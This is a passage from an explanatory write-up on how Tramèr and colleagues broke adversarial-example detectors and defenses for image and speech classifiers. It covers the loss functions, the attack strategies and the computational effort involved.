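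The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples. A version of the detector that needs much more computation, with ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies per image, caught only 10%. With ten tests, a clean image has ten chances to fail, so each test has to be more lenient to keep the false-positive rate the same.

Some examples were still caught because matching the logits at x′ doesn't guarantee a match at x′ plus noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the logit-matching loss over noisy copies as well, and the detection rate fell to 0%. The table compares the four combinations.

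| What the attack optimizes | Detected without EOT | Detected with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD loss | 99.1% | 71.4% |
| Distance to a real image's logits | 17% | 0% |

EOT suits a random defense, and the original evaluation used it, but with a loss that produced examples the detector could recognize. Changing the loss alone lowered detection by about 82 percentage points, far more than the 28 or so from adding EOT alone, although the false-positive rates behind these figures differ somewhat.

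Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had already evaded this defense seven months earlier with a very similar attack, published in July 2019 in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. They computed the average logits of each class, once for clean images and once for noisy ones, and made the adversarial example match both averages instead of copying a single image. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 5%.

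They also repeated the attack that averages over noise, and its success depended heavily on the noise level. One level reduced detection from 96.6% to 3.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but at a level a hundred times higher, the detector still caught 77.6%. The original figure of 71.4% was therefore unreliable even for the kind of attack that produced it.

### A classifier that models each class

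A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and chooses the class that best accounts for the input, whereas an ordinary classifier learns which features separate the classes. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, reasoned that the generative approach should make attacks harder. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that an ordinary network labels it "dog", the image should still be an improbable picture of a dog. A good generative model would either keep the right label or give the image a low probability under every class.

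Tramèr and colleagues attacked the version that had seemed most robust. To classify an image, it does the following for every class k:

1. An encoder network takes the image and the class, and outputs the mean and spread of a list of hidden numbers called a latent vector.
2. The model draws ten random latent vectors from that distribution.
3. For each vector, one decoder network reconstructs the image and another predicts its label.
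4. The model scores each vector and combines the ten scores into the logit for class k.

The score has four terms:

score = −‖x − x*‖² − L_CE(y*, k) + log p(η) − log q(η)

Here x* is the reconstructed image, y* is the predicted label and η is the latent vector. A class scores well if the reconstruction is close to the input and the label decoder's prediction matches the class. The third term is higher for latent vectors that are typical overall, and the fourth corrects for how likely the encoder was to draw this particular vector.

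A detector then compares the class probabilities with their average for the predicted class. It rejects the image if the two distributions are too far apart, as measured by KL divergence.

Two of the purely generative versions classified fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. So for that dataset, Li and colleagues ran each image through part of VGG16, an ordinary image classifier, and gave the generative model the resulting features instead of the pixels.

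### A trade-off that one attack could not escape

The original paper includes an attack that targets the classifier and detector together by minimizing a weighted sum of two losses. The table shows MNIST results at ε = 0.2 with a related detector, which rejects images improbable for the predicted class. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Weight on evading the detector | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Wrong and undetected |
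|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

As the weight rises, the attack evades the detector more often but fools the classifier less. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that an attacker can't defeat both at once. But the trade-off is evidence only about this attack, because gradient descent on a weighted sum may converge to a compromise that achieves neither goal even when some image achieves both.

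Other results in the paper suggested that the attacks were weak. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, the attacks failed to bring accuracy to zero, even though an attacker can turn every image gray at that setting. To check for masked gradients, the researchers compared PGD with SPSA, a query-based attack. SPSA did much worse, leaving 79.0% accuracy at ε = 0.3 compared with 29.7% for PGD, and they concluded that gradient masking was unlikely. But SPSA tends to do badly against randomized models like this one.

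### Wrong by chance

Tramèr and colleagues first tried more PGD steps and more random draws, without success. They then added random changes to the images, and after a few thousand attempts accuracy on MNIST had dropped below 50%.

The changes were unnecessary. When the attackers submitted the same unaltered test image several times, the model misclassified it 5 to 10% of the time, because ten latent vectors give only a rough estimate of each score. As with ME-Net, an attacker could resubmit an image until the model misclassified it. Drawing more vectors would fix this but make every classification slower.

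The attackers wanted adversarial examples that worked reliably, so they compared each of the score's four terms between the true class and the other classes. Only the label term differed much. In an invented example, a handwritten 4 scores −70.1 for class 4 and −79.5 for class 9, with label terms of −0.1 and −9.0. The label term accounts for 8.9 points of the 9.4-point difference, so the attacker can ignore the other three terms.

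PGD on the label term alone, averaged over 100 latent vectors, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack was not designed to evade the detector, but the detector still caught only 20% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

The label decoder, whose term decided the outcome, is the least generative part of the model. It maps hidden features to a label, much as an ordinary classifier does. The reconstruction, which was supposed to expose a false label, had little influence. Li and colleagues also built versions without a label decoder, and this attack would need changes to work on those.

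### Matching features to pass the detector

The attackers next tried to minimize the KL divergence directly, which was slow and didn't work. Matching the label decoder's output to its output for a real image of another class succeeded on 99% of the CIFAR-10 images. Only then did they notice a simpler target. On CIFAR-10, everything the defense knows about an image passes through the VGG16 features Φ, so they minimized

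‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²

and succeeded every time.

Feature matching worked better against Generative Classifiers than logit matching first did against The Odds are Odd, because the detector in Generative Classifiers uses only the matched features. If it accepts the real image, it must also accept an adversarial image with the same features. The noise test in The Odds are Odd, however, runs the whole network again on noisy versions of the input, so the attacker has to match the response to noise as well.

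This result is weak evidence about generative classifiers in general, because VGG16 was an ordinary network with no defense, and the attack changed the generative model's input. The MNIST model is a better test because it works on pixels. There, each adversarial example succeeded 90% of the time, and clean images also failed about 10% of the time. To test whether the model's randomness caused the remaining failures, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, which did not affect accuracy on clean images. PGD on the label term then succeeded on every image, provided it stopped as soon as the current image also passed the detector.

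Li and colleagues had not claimed that their defense was robust to all possible attacks, and had warned that the CIFAR-10 version in particular was unlikely to be.

### Stable under noise, yet close to a boundary

The last of the three defenses combines a noise test with a test meant to catch attackers who prepare for noise. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) starts from two facts about ordinary images. Random noise rarely changes their label, but a gradient attack can change it in very few steps. The second fact is the weakness that makes adversarial examples possible, and the defense uses it as a sign that an image is genuine.

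Their detector accepts an image only if it passes two checks:

- Gaussian noise must not change the predicted probabilities much.
- PGD must be able to change the label within a small number of steps, both toward a randomly chosen class and toward any other class.

An earlier defense relied on noise alone, and attackers beat it by pushing images so far into the wrong class that noise didn't change their classification. The second check rejects such images because PGD needs many steps to move them out of that class. An image just across the boundary passes this check but fails the noise test. Yu and colleagues argued that an image altered to pass one check would fail the other.

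Their ImageNet experiments seemed to confirm this. With a small learning rate, the noise check caught 58.5% of the adversarial examples and the check toward a chosen class caught 20.5%. With a rate ten times higher, they caught 6.6% and 72.4%. The complete detector caught at least 49% under every attack setting, while an older detector caught almost none.

These figures used a bound of 0.1, about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, which gave the attacker a lot of freedom. The false-positive rate was 20%, so 49% is better than random rejection but far from reliable. On CIFAR-10 the worst case was 37.4%, and Yu and colleagues advised against using the detector there because CIFAR-10 images have the two properties to a lesser degree.

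### Four losses and a missing sign

The original evaluation attacked the detector with a sum of four losses:

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

The first term makes the classifier choose the wrong class, and the second makes the prediction stable under noise. The third makes one gradient step toward a random other class nearly enough to reach it, and the fourth makes one step away from the current class nearly enough to leave it. Yu and colleagues set λ to 2 or 3 to prioritize fooling the classifier.

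They made a serious effort to check this attack. They still could not defeat the defense by leaving out the last two terms, computing the difficult gradients exactly instead of using BPDA, or running the Boundary Attack. They suggested that their attack might be the best possible gradient-based attack. The third loss stayed high when the second fell during the attack, which they took as proof that the two checks conflict.

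Tramèr and colleagues thought it showed a problem with the loss. Combining even two terms usually requires carefully adjusting the weight between them, and this loss used a single weight for four terms. The last two terms also contain a gradient step, and BPDA works well only on functions that are already almost differentiable.

They were also suspicious of a gap between two versions of the attack. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, the defense failed 8.5% of the time when the attack used cross-entropy and 32% of the time when it used the margin loss. Success rates with these two losses normally differ by only a few percentage points. They found in the code that PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign.

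The size of the cross-entropy gradient can be close to 1 when the model is undecided and 0.00001 or less when the model is confident. Taking the sign removes this variation, so every pixel moves by a full step. Yu and colleagues told the attackers that leaving out the sign was deliberate. Their paper describes optimizing the attack with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each pixel, so it is unclear how much the missing sign weakened the attack.

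Omitting the sign matters more inside the detector, which counts PGD steps to judge how far an image is from a boundary. For one of its ImageNet checks, the detector took up to 200 steps of size 0.005 within a range of 0.03. With the sign, a pixel can cross that range in six steps. Without it, a gradient of 0.00001 moves the image by only about 0.00001 over all 200 steps, a tiny fraction of one brightness level. The count therefore depended on the model's confidence as well as on distance, and Tramèr and colleagues thought the defense would probably have been stronger with ordinary PGD.

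### Searching the line between two images

They could have tried a feature adversary again, but chose to build an image that passes both checks without optimizing any of the four losses together. They first ran 100 steps of PGD, with the sign, to get a high-confidence adversarial example x′. Then they looked at the images on the straight line between it and the original:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

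The interpolated image is the original at α = 0 and the adversarial example x′ at α = 1. Every image in between stays within the perturbation bound, because it contains only a fraction α of the full change. Images near x′ are stable under noise but too far from the decision boundary. Images just past the point where the label changes are close enough to the boundary but unstable under noise. The attack works if some image between these two points passes both checks.

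Trying 1,000 evenly spaced values of α often worked, but took several minutes per image because the detector runs PGD for each value. It also sometimes missed usable values that fell between the ones tried. A binary search solves both problems. In this invented example, the label changes at α = 0.30, the noise check passes from 0.34 upward, and the boundary check passes up to 0.37.

| α | Label | Stable under noise? | Near a boundary? | Next move |
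|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wrong | Yes | No | Toward the original |
| 0.25 | Correct | Not relevant | Not relevant | Toward x′ |
| 0.375 | Wrong | Yes | No | Toward the original |
| 0.3125 | Wrong | No | Yes | Toward x′ |
| 0.34375 | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Finished |

If an image fails both checks, the attack generates a new x′ and starts over.

The search rule printed in the 2020 paper adjusts α in the wrong direction. When an image is stable but too far from the boundary, α is too large, so the search should lower its upper limit. The printed rule raises the lower limit, which would move α from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, and bring the example closer to x′, where the boundary check never passes. Since the attack succeeded on almost every image, the mistake is almost certainly in the text, not the program. Swapping either the two updates or the two endpoints corrects it. The printed rule also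 omits the label check, which the search needs because an unaltered original would normally pass both tests.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and under 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both. The ImageNet result matters more because Yu and colleagues had recommended their detector for images of that kind. In their experiments, adversarial examples failed either the noise check or the boundary check, depending on the learning rate. Examples that pass both checks exist, but their own attack rarely found them, and they had assumed there were none.

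### Can a detector resist imitation?

A detector has to accept real images of every class, so an attacker who can imitate one closely enough will get through. The perturbation bound limits how close the imitation can be. On ordinary networks, a small change was enough to copy the logits or features of a completely different image. This is much harder on adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues expected that plain logit matching would probably fail against The Odds are Odd if that defense protected such a network, but they left open whether another attack would succeed.

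A detector can also be trained on the attacks it will face. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the fixed noise test with a small neural network that takes the clean and noisy logits as input, and trained it on their own imitations. It then caught 62.7% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 1.7% once the attack also targeted the new detector. They then attacked the detector and retrained it on the results, repeating this 25 times. The final version caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of those made for it.

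They concluded that the statistics of logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from one ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and one small type of detector. Researchers have kept trying the approach. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) proposed RADAR, which retrains a detector on examples optimized to fool both the detector and the classifier. The 25 rounds of 2019 show why such a detector needs to be tested with a new attack after its last round of training, since success against the examples it was trained on is very little evidence that it will detect new ones.

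## What went wrong when the authors' own adaptive attack was nearly right?

The two remaining defenses, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and Temporal Dependency, can also reject inputs. The researchers who proposed each defense had tested it with an attack very close to the one that later broke it. The original attack on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training used a slightly wrong objective. The original attack on Temporal Dependency had the right objective as described, and the mistake was probably in the code.

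### One detector per class

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, trained a separate network for each class to distinguish clean images of that class from altered images of all the others. The cat detector, for example, should give a high score to an ordinary photograph of a cat and a low score to a photograph of a dog that an attacker has altered to pass as a cat. For each detector h_k, they minimized

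E[ max over δ of L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E[ L(h_k(x), 1) ]

The first average is over images of other classes, and the second is over clean images of class k. L penalizes errors in deciding whether an input is a clean image of class k. The training is asymmetrical because PGD searches for the worst change δ only for images of other classes.

The defense can use these detectors in two ways. The integrated classifier labels an image with an ordinary network, then rejects the image if the detector for that label gives it too low a score. The generative classifier uses only the detectors. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low.

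Tramèr and colleagues initially believed this defense would withstand their attacks. It consists of ordinary networks, with no component likely to mask gradients. Yin and colleagues had also attacked the detectors individually before attacking the whole defense, and longer attacks made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, one detector scored a random clean image of its class above a random altered image of another class 92.2% of the time under a 20-step attack and 92.0% under a 500-step attack. When Yin and colleagues heavily altered an image to raise a detector's score, recognizable features of that detector's class appeared, as happens with adversarially trained classifiers.

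Yin and colleagues had improved their adaptive attack by trial and error. They first treated the classifier and the detectors as a single function, as Carlini and Wagner had done in 2017, but this attack tended to get stuck, with the label flipping back and forth while the detectors still firmly rejected the image. They replaced this attack with a two-stage one that worked much better.

### A loss that can rise for nothing

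Against the integrated classifier, the two-stage attack first raises the ordinary margin loss until the network gives a wrong label. It then maximizes

max over i ≠ y of h_i(x′)

which is the highest score from any detector except the one for the true class y. Against the generative classifier, the attack maximizes this score from the start.

Neither loss is consistent. Suppose a generative classifier has three classes and rejects images whose top score is below 0. The following scores for a photograph of a cat are invented.

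| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Ship score | Original loss | Dog's lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | Cat |
| All scores raised by 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −2 | Cat |
| Cat score lowered | 0.5 | 0.9 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Dog |

Raising every score by 4 raises the loss from 1 to 5, but the answer is still "cat". The image in the last row fools the defense, but its loss is lower than the clean photograph's. A perfect optimizer would therefore return the second image, which doesn't fool the defense, instead of the third.

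An inconsistent loss differs from the problem with k-Winners-Take-All, where the attack had a sensible goal but the gradients did not lead toward it. Tramèr and colleagues consider the inconsistent loss the deeper fault. It is also harder to notice, because running the attack for longer shows whether the search has converged but not whether it had the right objective.

With the integrated classifier, the original loss can raise the wrong detector's score. Suppose the network now labels the altered cat "dog", the dog detector gives it −4, and the ship detector gives it −1. The attack works on the ship score because it is higher. Even if that score reaches 3, the defense still checks the dog detector and rejects the image. The attack has then used up part of its 8/255 on a detector that plays no role. (The 2020 paper describes this loss as raising all the other detectors' scores, but the formula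 contains only the highest one.)

An attack with an inconsistent loss can still succeed, as one did against EMPIR. But if such an attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the defense is robust.

### Naming the target

An obvious repair for the integrated classifier is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the current label. Tramèr and colleagues decided against this because the label can change during the attack. If it switches from "dog" to "ship", all the work on the dog detector is wasted. They instead picked a target class t in advance and maximized

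L(x′, t) = L_t(x′) if L_t(x′) < κ, and h_t(x′) otherwise

Here L_t is the lead of class t over the highest-scoring other class, measured in the network's logits for the integrated classifier and in the detectors' scores for the generative classifier. The attack makes the model choose t by a small margin κ, then raises the score of t's detector. For the integrated classifier, the attack stops optimizing against the network once the margin reaches κ, because the defense doesn't use the network's confidence.

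Choosing a target class t simplifies the objective because the attack then only has to make the classifier rank t first and t's detector accept the image. These two conditions stay the same when another class moves ahead. The multi-targeted attack ran 100 steps of PGD toward each of the nine wrong classes.

In the table above, the dog's lead ranks the images sensibly, at −2, −2 and 0.4. The full two-stage loss isn't strictly consistent either. Its value can drop when the attack moves to the second stage, since a lead and a detector score are different quantities. This does little harm in practice because PGD follows the slope of the current stage's loss and never compares values from both stages.

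The new attack had a large effect on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with thresholds that reject 5% of clean images:

| Classifier | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

Some of the drop may come from extra computation. The original attack took 20 steps and the new one took 900, and the 2020 paper doesn't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the loss.

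The generative classifier's 37% accuracy is lower than that of an ordinary adversarially trained network. Yin and colleagues themselves measured 46.9% for the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's laboratory. They also counted it as a success whenever their defense rejected an altered image, an advantage the ordinary network did not have.

The training probably explains this weakness. The cat detector learns to give low scores to altered dogs and ships, but its training includes no altered cats, so it doesn't learn to keep giving cats high scores under attack. An attacker can therefore lower the true class's score, as in the last row of the first table, but the original loss had no term for this. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that adversarially training all the detectors on every image might make the defense more robust.

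### Reasons to stop above zero

Attackers who leave a defense with 37% accuracy need to explain why a better attack wouldn't lower it much further. Tramèr and colleagues gave four reasons:

- The defense is simple and has no component likely to mask gradients.
- Raising a detector's score produces recognizable features, as in other robust models.
- Their attacks were simple, so they were less likely to contain bugs or waste the permitted change on unnecessary goals.
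- Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using 10 random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

Before the attackers cut the defense's accuracy by 18 or 19 points, its simplicity and recognizable features had persuaded them that it would hold up. Those two qualities are decent evidence that the detectors are somewhat robust, but they don't show whether the true accuracy under attack is 37% or 25%. A simple attack is easier to get right, but it may not be the best one.

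The test with more steps and restarts is the only measurement among the four. It checks the search but not the loss. The original detector results had also barely changed when the attack ran longer. The test is stronger evidence here because the new loss is much closer to what the attacker wants. However, every run used PGD, and the Brendel-Bethge attack had succeeded against Ensemble Diversity where more PGD steps no longer helped. The 2020 paper reports no attack of that kind on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training.

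Together, these reasons make it unlikely that better attacks would reduce accuracy to zero, especially for the generative classifier. The detectors are adversarially trained, and better attacks on such models have usually lowered accuracy by only a few points. But 11% and 37% are still upper limits on accuracy under attack. Tramèr and his co-authors acknowledged that the defense has no mathematical guarantee and that any evaluation of it would remain empirical. They left reducing the accuracy further as an exercise for readers.

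### Transcribing a recording twice

Temporal Dependency is a defense for speech recognizers against attackers who add faint noise to a recording so that it is transcribed as a phrase of their choice. Yang, Li and colleagues proposed it in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018). The defense transcribes each recording twice, once in full and once using only the first part, usually half, then compares the partial transcript with an equally long piece from the start of the full one. For ordinary speech, the two should nearly match. The attacker has tuned the noise to produce a phrase from the whole recording, so cutting the recording short should disrupt that phrase.

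These examples come from their experiments:

| Recording | Full transcript | First half alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps |
| Altered, short phrase | hey google | he is |
| Altered, longer phrase | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate |

Ignoring spaces, the original's partial transcript has 22 letters and differs from the start of the full one by one letter. "Thes on adequate" has 14 letters and needs ten single-letter edits to match. When Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch in words, a randomly chosen altered recording had a larger mismatch than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 93% of the time.

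*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which presents another attack on speech recognition, called this the only method designed specifically to detect adversarial audio and described its results as excellent.

Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks. One altered only the first half of the recording and worked for 2% of the samples. Another altered the two halves separately and joined them, but the transcript of the joined recording did not always match the transcripts of the halves. In one case the halves were transcribed as "this is an" and "adversarial example", while the joined recording was transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift".

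The remaining attack optimized both transcripts together, by minimizing

‖δ‖² + c · [ ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)_k, t_k) ]

δ is the added noise, t is the target phrase, and the subscript k means only the first part. The loss ℓ measures how far a transcript is from the desired text. When both the attack and the detector used the first half, altered recordings had the larger mismatch only 61% of the time when measured in words and 52% when measured in letters. Since chance is 50%, this attack nearly defeated the basic detector.

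The detector did better when it chose the length of the first part at random, from 20% to 80% of the recording. But its advantage shrank as the attack prepared for more lengths:

| Lengths the attack prepared for | Altered recording has the larger mismatch, in words |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% |
| 2 | 80.1% |
| 3 | 78.5% |
| 4 | 74.2% |
| 5 | 73.4% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version appeared robust in all cases. The steady decline suggests that it was only harder to attack.

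### An unlimited attack that sometimes failed

Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the evaluation's attack contained an error because it often failed even with no limit on the amount of noise. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole recording with a clear recording of someone saying the target phrase. The recognizer would transcribe it correctly, and the detector would accept it as ordinary speech.

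Tramèr and his co-authors first noticed that the loss used a single weight c for both transcripts, so one term might dominate the other. But when they wrote the attack themselves, it worked with a single weight. They then suspected that a detail of Yang and colleagues' program caused the problem, since the original code for attacking speech recognizers is complicated. That code starts with a generous limit on the noise and lowers the limit by 10% each time it succeeds. If Yang and colleagues' program lowered the limit as soon as the full transcript was right, before the recording also passed the detector, the rest of the search might have become much harder. Tramèr and his co-authors could not confirm this because the attack code had not been released.

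The new attack lowered the limit only after the full transcript matched the target phrase and the partial transcript matched the beginning of that phrase exactly. The attackers also had to decide what text to aim for in the partial transcript. Aiming for the current full transcript, which the detector compares it with, creates a conflict. If the target is "hey google" and the full transcript is currently "then google", one part of the loss pushes the start of the recording toward "hey" while the other pushes it toward "then".

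The full transcript must eventually become the target phrase, so Tramèr and colleagues aimed the partial transcript at the beginning of that phrase throughout the attack. As with the image detectors, specifying the target kept the goal from changing during the attack.

However, the loss that Yang and colleagues published already does this, since t_k is the first part of the target phrase. Unless their program differed from the formula, this detail can't explain why their attack did worse, but the length of t_k might. If t_k was a fixed half of the phrase, the recognizer had to produce exactly "hey g" from the first half of the recording. The new attack required only as many characters of the phrase as the recognizer was currently producing. This matches the detector's comparison, which would also accept "hey" or "hey goo".

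The attackers defeated the random version by optimizing for the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at the same time. The resulting examples also passed at lengths in between. Every attack produced the chosen phrase and evaded the detector.

That 100% success rate doesn't show how strong the defense is, because a working attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed. A useful defense would force the attacker to make larger changes, so Tramèr and colleagues reported the largest change to any value in the sound wave. The median over the recordings was 46 with the detector and 41 without it, on a 16-bit scale of 65,536 levels. The detector made the necessary noise about 12% larger, or one decibel louder. This small benefit is an upper limit, because a better attack might need less noise.

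### Later versions of the image detectors

In their ICLR abstract, Yin and colleagues promised a "performance guarantee" against attackers limited by a norm. The final version of *GAT*, from October 2022, drops that phrase from its abstract, and a footnote refers readers to the 2020 study for "a thorough evaluation of the proposed method". But Yin and colleagues kept the original attack losses and the results based on them, and still wrote that the method can withstand adaptive attacks. They also kept the statement that the generative classifier and an ordinary adversarially trained one make similar numbers of errors on altered CIFAR-10 images. That statement is hard to reconcile with the drop to 37%.

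In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) continued the work with a newer generative classifier. It performed about as well as an ordinary adversarially trained classifier of similar size on clean images and under limited changes, and much better when the changes were larger than those used in training. The earlier paper reports a similar result for MNIST. With both models trained at ε = 0.3, the ordinary one misclassified 94.1% of the altered images at ε = 0.4, while the generative one still showed some robustness. That comparison used the inconsistent loss against the generative classifier, so the real gap may be smaller.

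## How much effort did the breaks take, and which faults recurred?

The table compares the claimed figure for each of the thirteen defenses with the figure after the break. The last column lists the most important change to the attack. Unless a cell gives another measure, the figures are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ bound of about 8/255.

| Defense | Claimed | After the break | Change that mattered most |
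|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaging over 20,000 nearby points |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy | 24.8% | Under 0.5% | Using the distance to a wrong class's center as the loss |
| Error-Correcting Codes | 57% | Under 5% | Putting a margin loss on the raw outputs |
| Ensemble Diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48% | 0% | Taking more and larger steps |
| EMPIR | 13.55% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 | Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes |
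| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform (MNIST) | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 changed pixels enough to fool it | Computing gradients through the correction step |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 43.9% | Computing gradients through the blending at every step |
| ME-Net | 41%, or 53% with adversarial training | 13 to 15%, or 32% | Averaging over 40 masks per step |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Copying the logits of a real image |
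| Generative Classifiers | At most 22% of attacks wrong and undetected (MNIST) | About 90% on MNIST, at least 99% on CIFAR-10 | Targeting the one term that decides the label, or the input features |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (ImageNet) | At least 49% of attacks detected | 0% detected, accuracy under 1% | Searching the line between two images |
| Temporal Dependency (speech) | Altered recording has the larger mismatch 73% of the time | Every attack evades it, with noise 12% larger | Matching the partial transcript to the target phrase |
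| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30% integrated, 55% generative | 11%, 37% | Choosing the target class in advance |

Each row compares two evaluations of the same defense, but the conditions sometimes differ. EMPIR, for example, did worse under the new attack even though the perturbation bound was less than a third as large. For Temporal Dependency, the last column follows Tramèr and colleagues, who call the handling of the partial transcript their most important change. The published loss was already very close to theirs, so a bug in the original code may have mattered more.

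### How many fell to zero?

In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, his slides for a 2021 talk, Carlini summed up the thirteen breaks as "adversarial accuracy of roughly 0%". This fits only eight of the thirteen, and only if the 5% for Error-Correcting Codes counts as roughly 0%.

Robust Sparse Fourier Transform didn't increase the size of the change an attack needed, and Temporal Dependency increased it only slightly. By this measure, the useful one for these two defenses, both are close to no defense at all.

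Accuracy with Mixup Inference fell to about the 42.5% that its adversarially trained network reached without the defense. Only ME-Net and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept a clear advantage over an ordinary undefended network, whose accuracy at this bound is about 0%.

Tramèr's summary in the August 2020 talk was more careful, saying that he and his colleagues had reduced accuracy "to baseline (usually 0%)". That description fits eleven of the thirteen defenses. Whether it fits the other two depends on the baseline. The adversarially trained ME-Net and both versions of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training did worse than an ordinary adversarially trained network, so they also failed as additions to the best existing method.

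Most of the robustness that survived came from adversarial training. ME-Net was the exception, keeping 13 to 15% accuracy under attack without it, which seems to come from training on masked images. Adversarial training did not always help, since k-Winners-Take-All completely removed its benefit. In the 2021 slides, Carlini included adversarial training in a short list of ideas that were not broken, along with certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof.

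### Counting attempts

Tramèr and colleagues describe what they tried, in the order they tried it, and often how many steps an attack took. They don't report how many hours they worked on any defense. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post dated one day after the paper, Carlini (2020) writes that the four researchers had spent the previous two months breaking the thirteen defenses. That averages between four and five calendar days per defense. Carlini doesn't say how much of the two months each researcher gave to the project, so the working hours can't be calculated from the post.

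The order of the attempted attacks gives a rougher measure of difficulty. A standard attack broke five of the defenses once someone ran it properly or through the whole defense: Ensemble Diversity, Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, Mixup Inference, ME-Net and EMPIR.

Breaking another five defenses required a different loss: Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy, Error-Correcting Codes, The Odds are Odd, Temporal Dependency and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. The attackers' early guess about what was wrong with each defense was usually close, and they spent most of their effort formulating the right objective.

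The attackers needed more than one attempt to find an attack that worked well against the remaining three defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, Generative Classifiers and Turning a Weakness into a Strength.

These groups are not sharply separated. The first good idea for attacking ME-Net removed most of its accuracy, but the attackers then failed to remove the remaining 15% in several more experiments. The attack on Temporal Dependency could also count as a standard attack with a mistake corrected.

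A NeurIPS reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper asked how many of the thirteen defenses really required a careful adaptive attack, since so many seemed to fall to a better-tuned PGD. Strictly, only Ensemble Diversity fell to retuned PGD alone, and it still kept 7% accuracy. Breaking the other four defenses in the easiest group took only a small adaptation of the attack, but someone had to work out which adaptation each required. For the remaining eight, no setting of ordinary PGD on the usual loss is known to have been enough.

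### Counting gradients

For six of the breaks, the published settings give the approximate number of times the attack evaluated the model for each image:

| Defense | Calculation | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| EMPIR | 100 steps | 100 |
| Mixup Inference | 50 steps × 15 blends | 750 |
| Ensemble Diversity | 3 runs × 250 steps, then 5 runs × 20 steps | 850 |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 9 target classes × 100 steps | 900 |
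| Error-Correcting Codes | 9 target classes × 5 starts × 100 steps | 4,500 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 steps × 20,000 points | 2,000,000 |

These totals are for an image on which the attack runs all its steps, and it can stop early on images it fools sooner. The units also differ. One evaluation of an ensemble runs three or four networks, while the attack on k-Winners-Take-All may have needed only the model's outputs, which take less computation than gradients. The figure for Ensemble Diversity leaves out the search for the starting points of its second attack.

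Even so, the attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed far more computation than the other five. If a graphics card can run 10,000 small images through the network every second, the attack's two million evaluations per image take 200 seconds. That is manageable for a single image, but attacking all 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 23 days. At the same speed, the other five attacks would take less than half a second per image, or somewhat longer once the extra networks and the gradients are included.

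The original evaluations seldom lacked computation. Pang and colleagues ran two of their seven attacks on Ensemble Diversity for 1,000 steps each, more than the 850 evaluations in the table. When they tested Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy, they used up to 8,192 queries per step of SPSA, and accuracy was still 37%. The attack that reduced it to under 0.5% needed only one gradient per step toward each wrong class.

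For Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the number of gradients computed depends more on the defense than on the attack. The attack took 100 steps of PGD and then ran a binary search along a line, where ten halvings narrow the position to about one part in a thousand. But the detector runs its own PGD every time it checks an image, for up to 200 steps in one of the ImageNet checks, so a short search can trigger thousands of gradient computations inside the defense.

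These counts cover only the final attack. They leave out the failed attempts, the time spent reading code, the choice of settings and, most importantly, the attackers' judgment about where to look. For example, the 900 evaluations for Asymmetrical Adversarial Training don't include the work of noticing that the old loss could rise even when the attack fooled nothing.

### Two and a half hours at the keyboard

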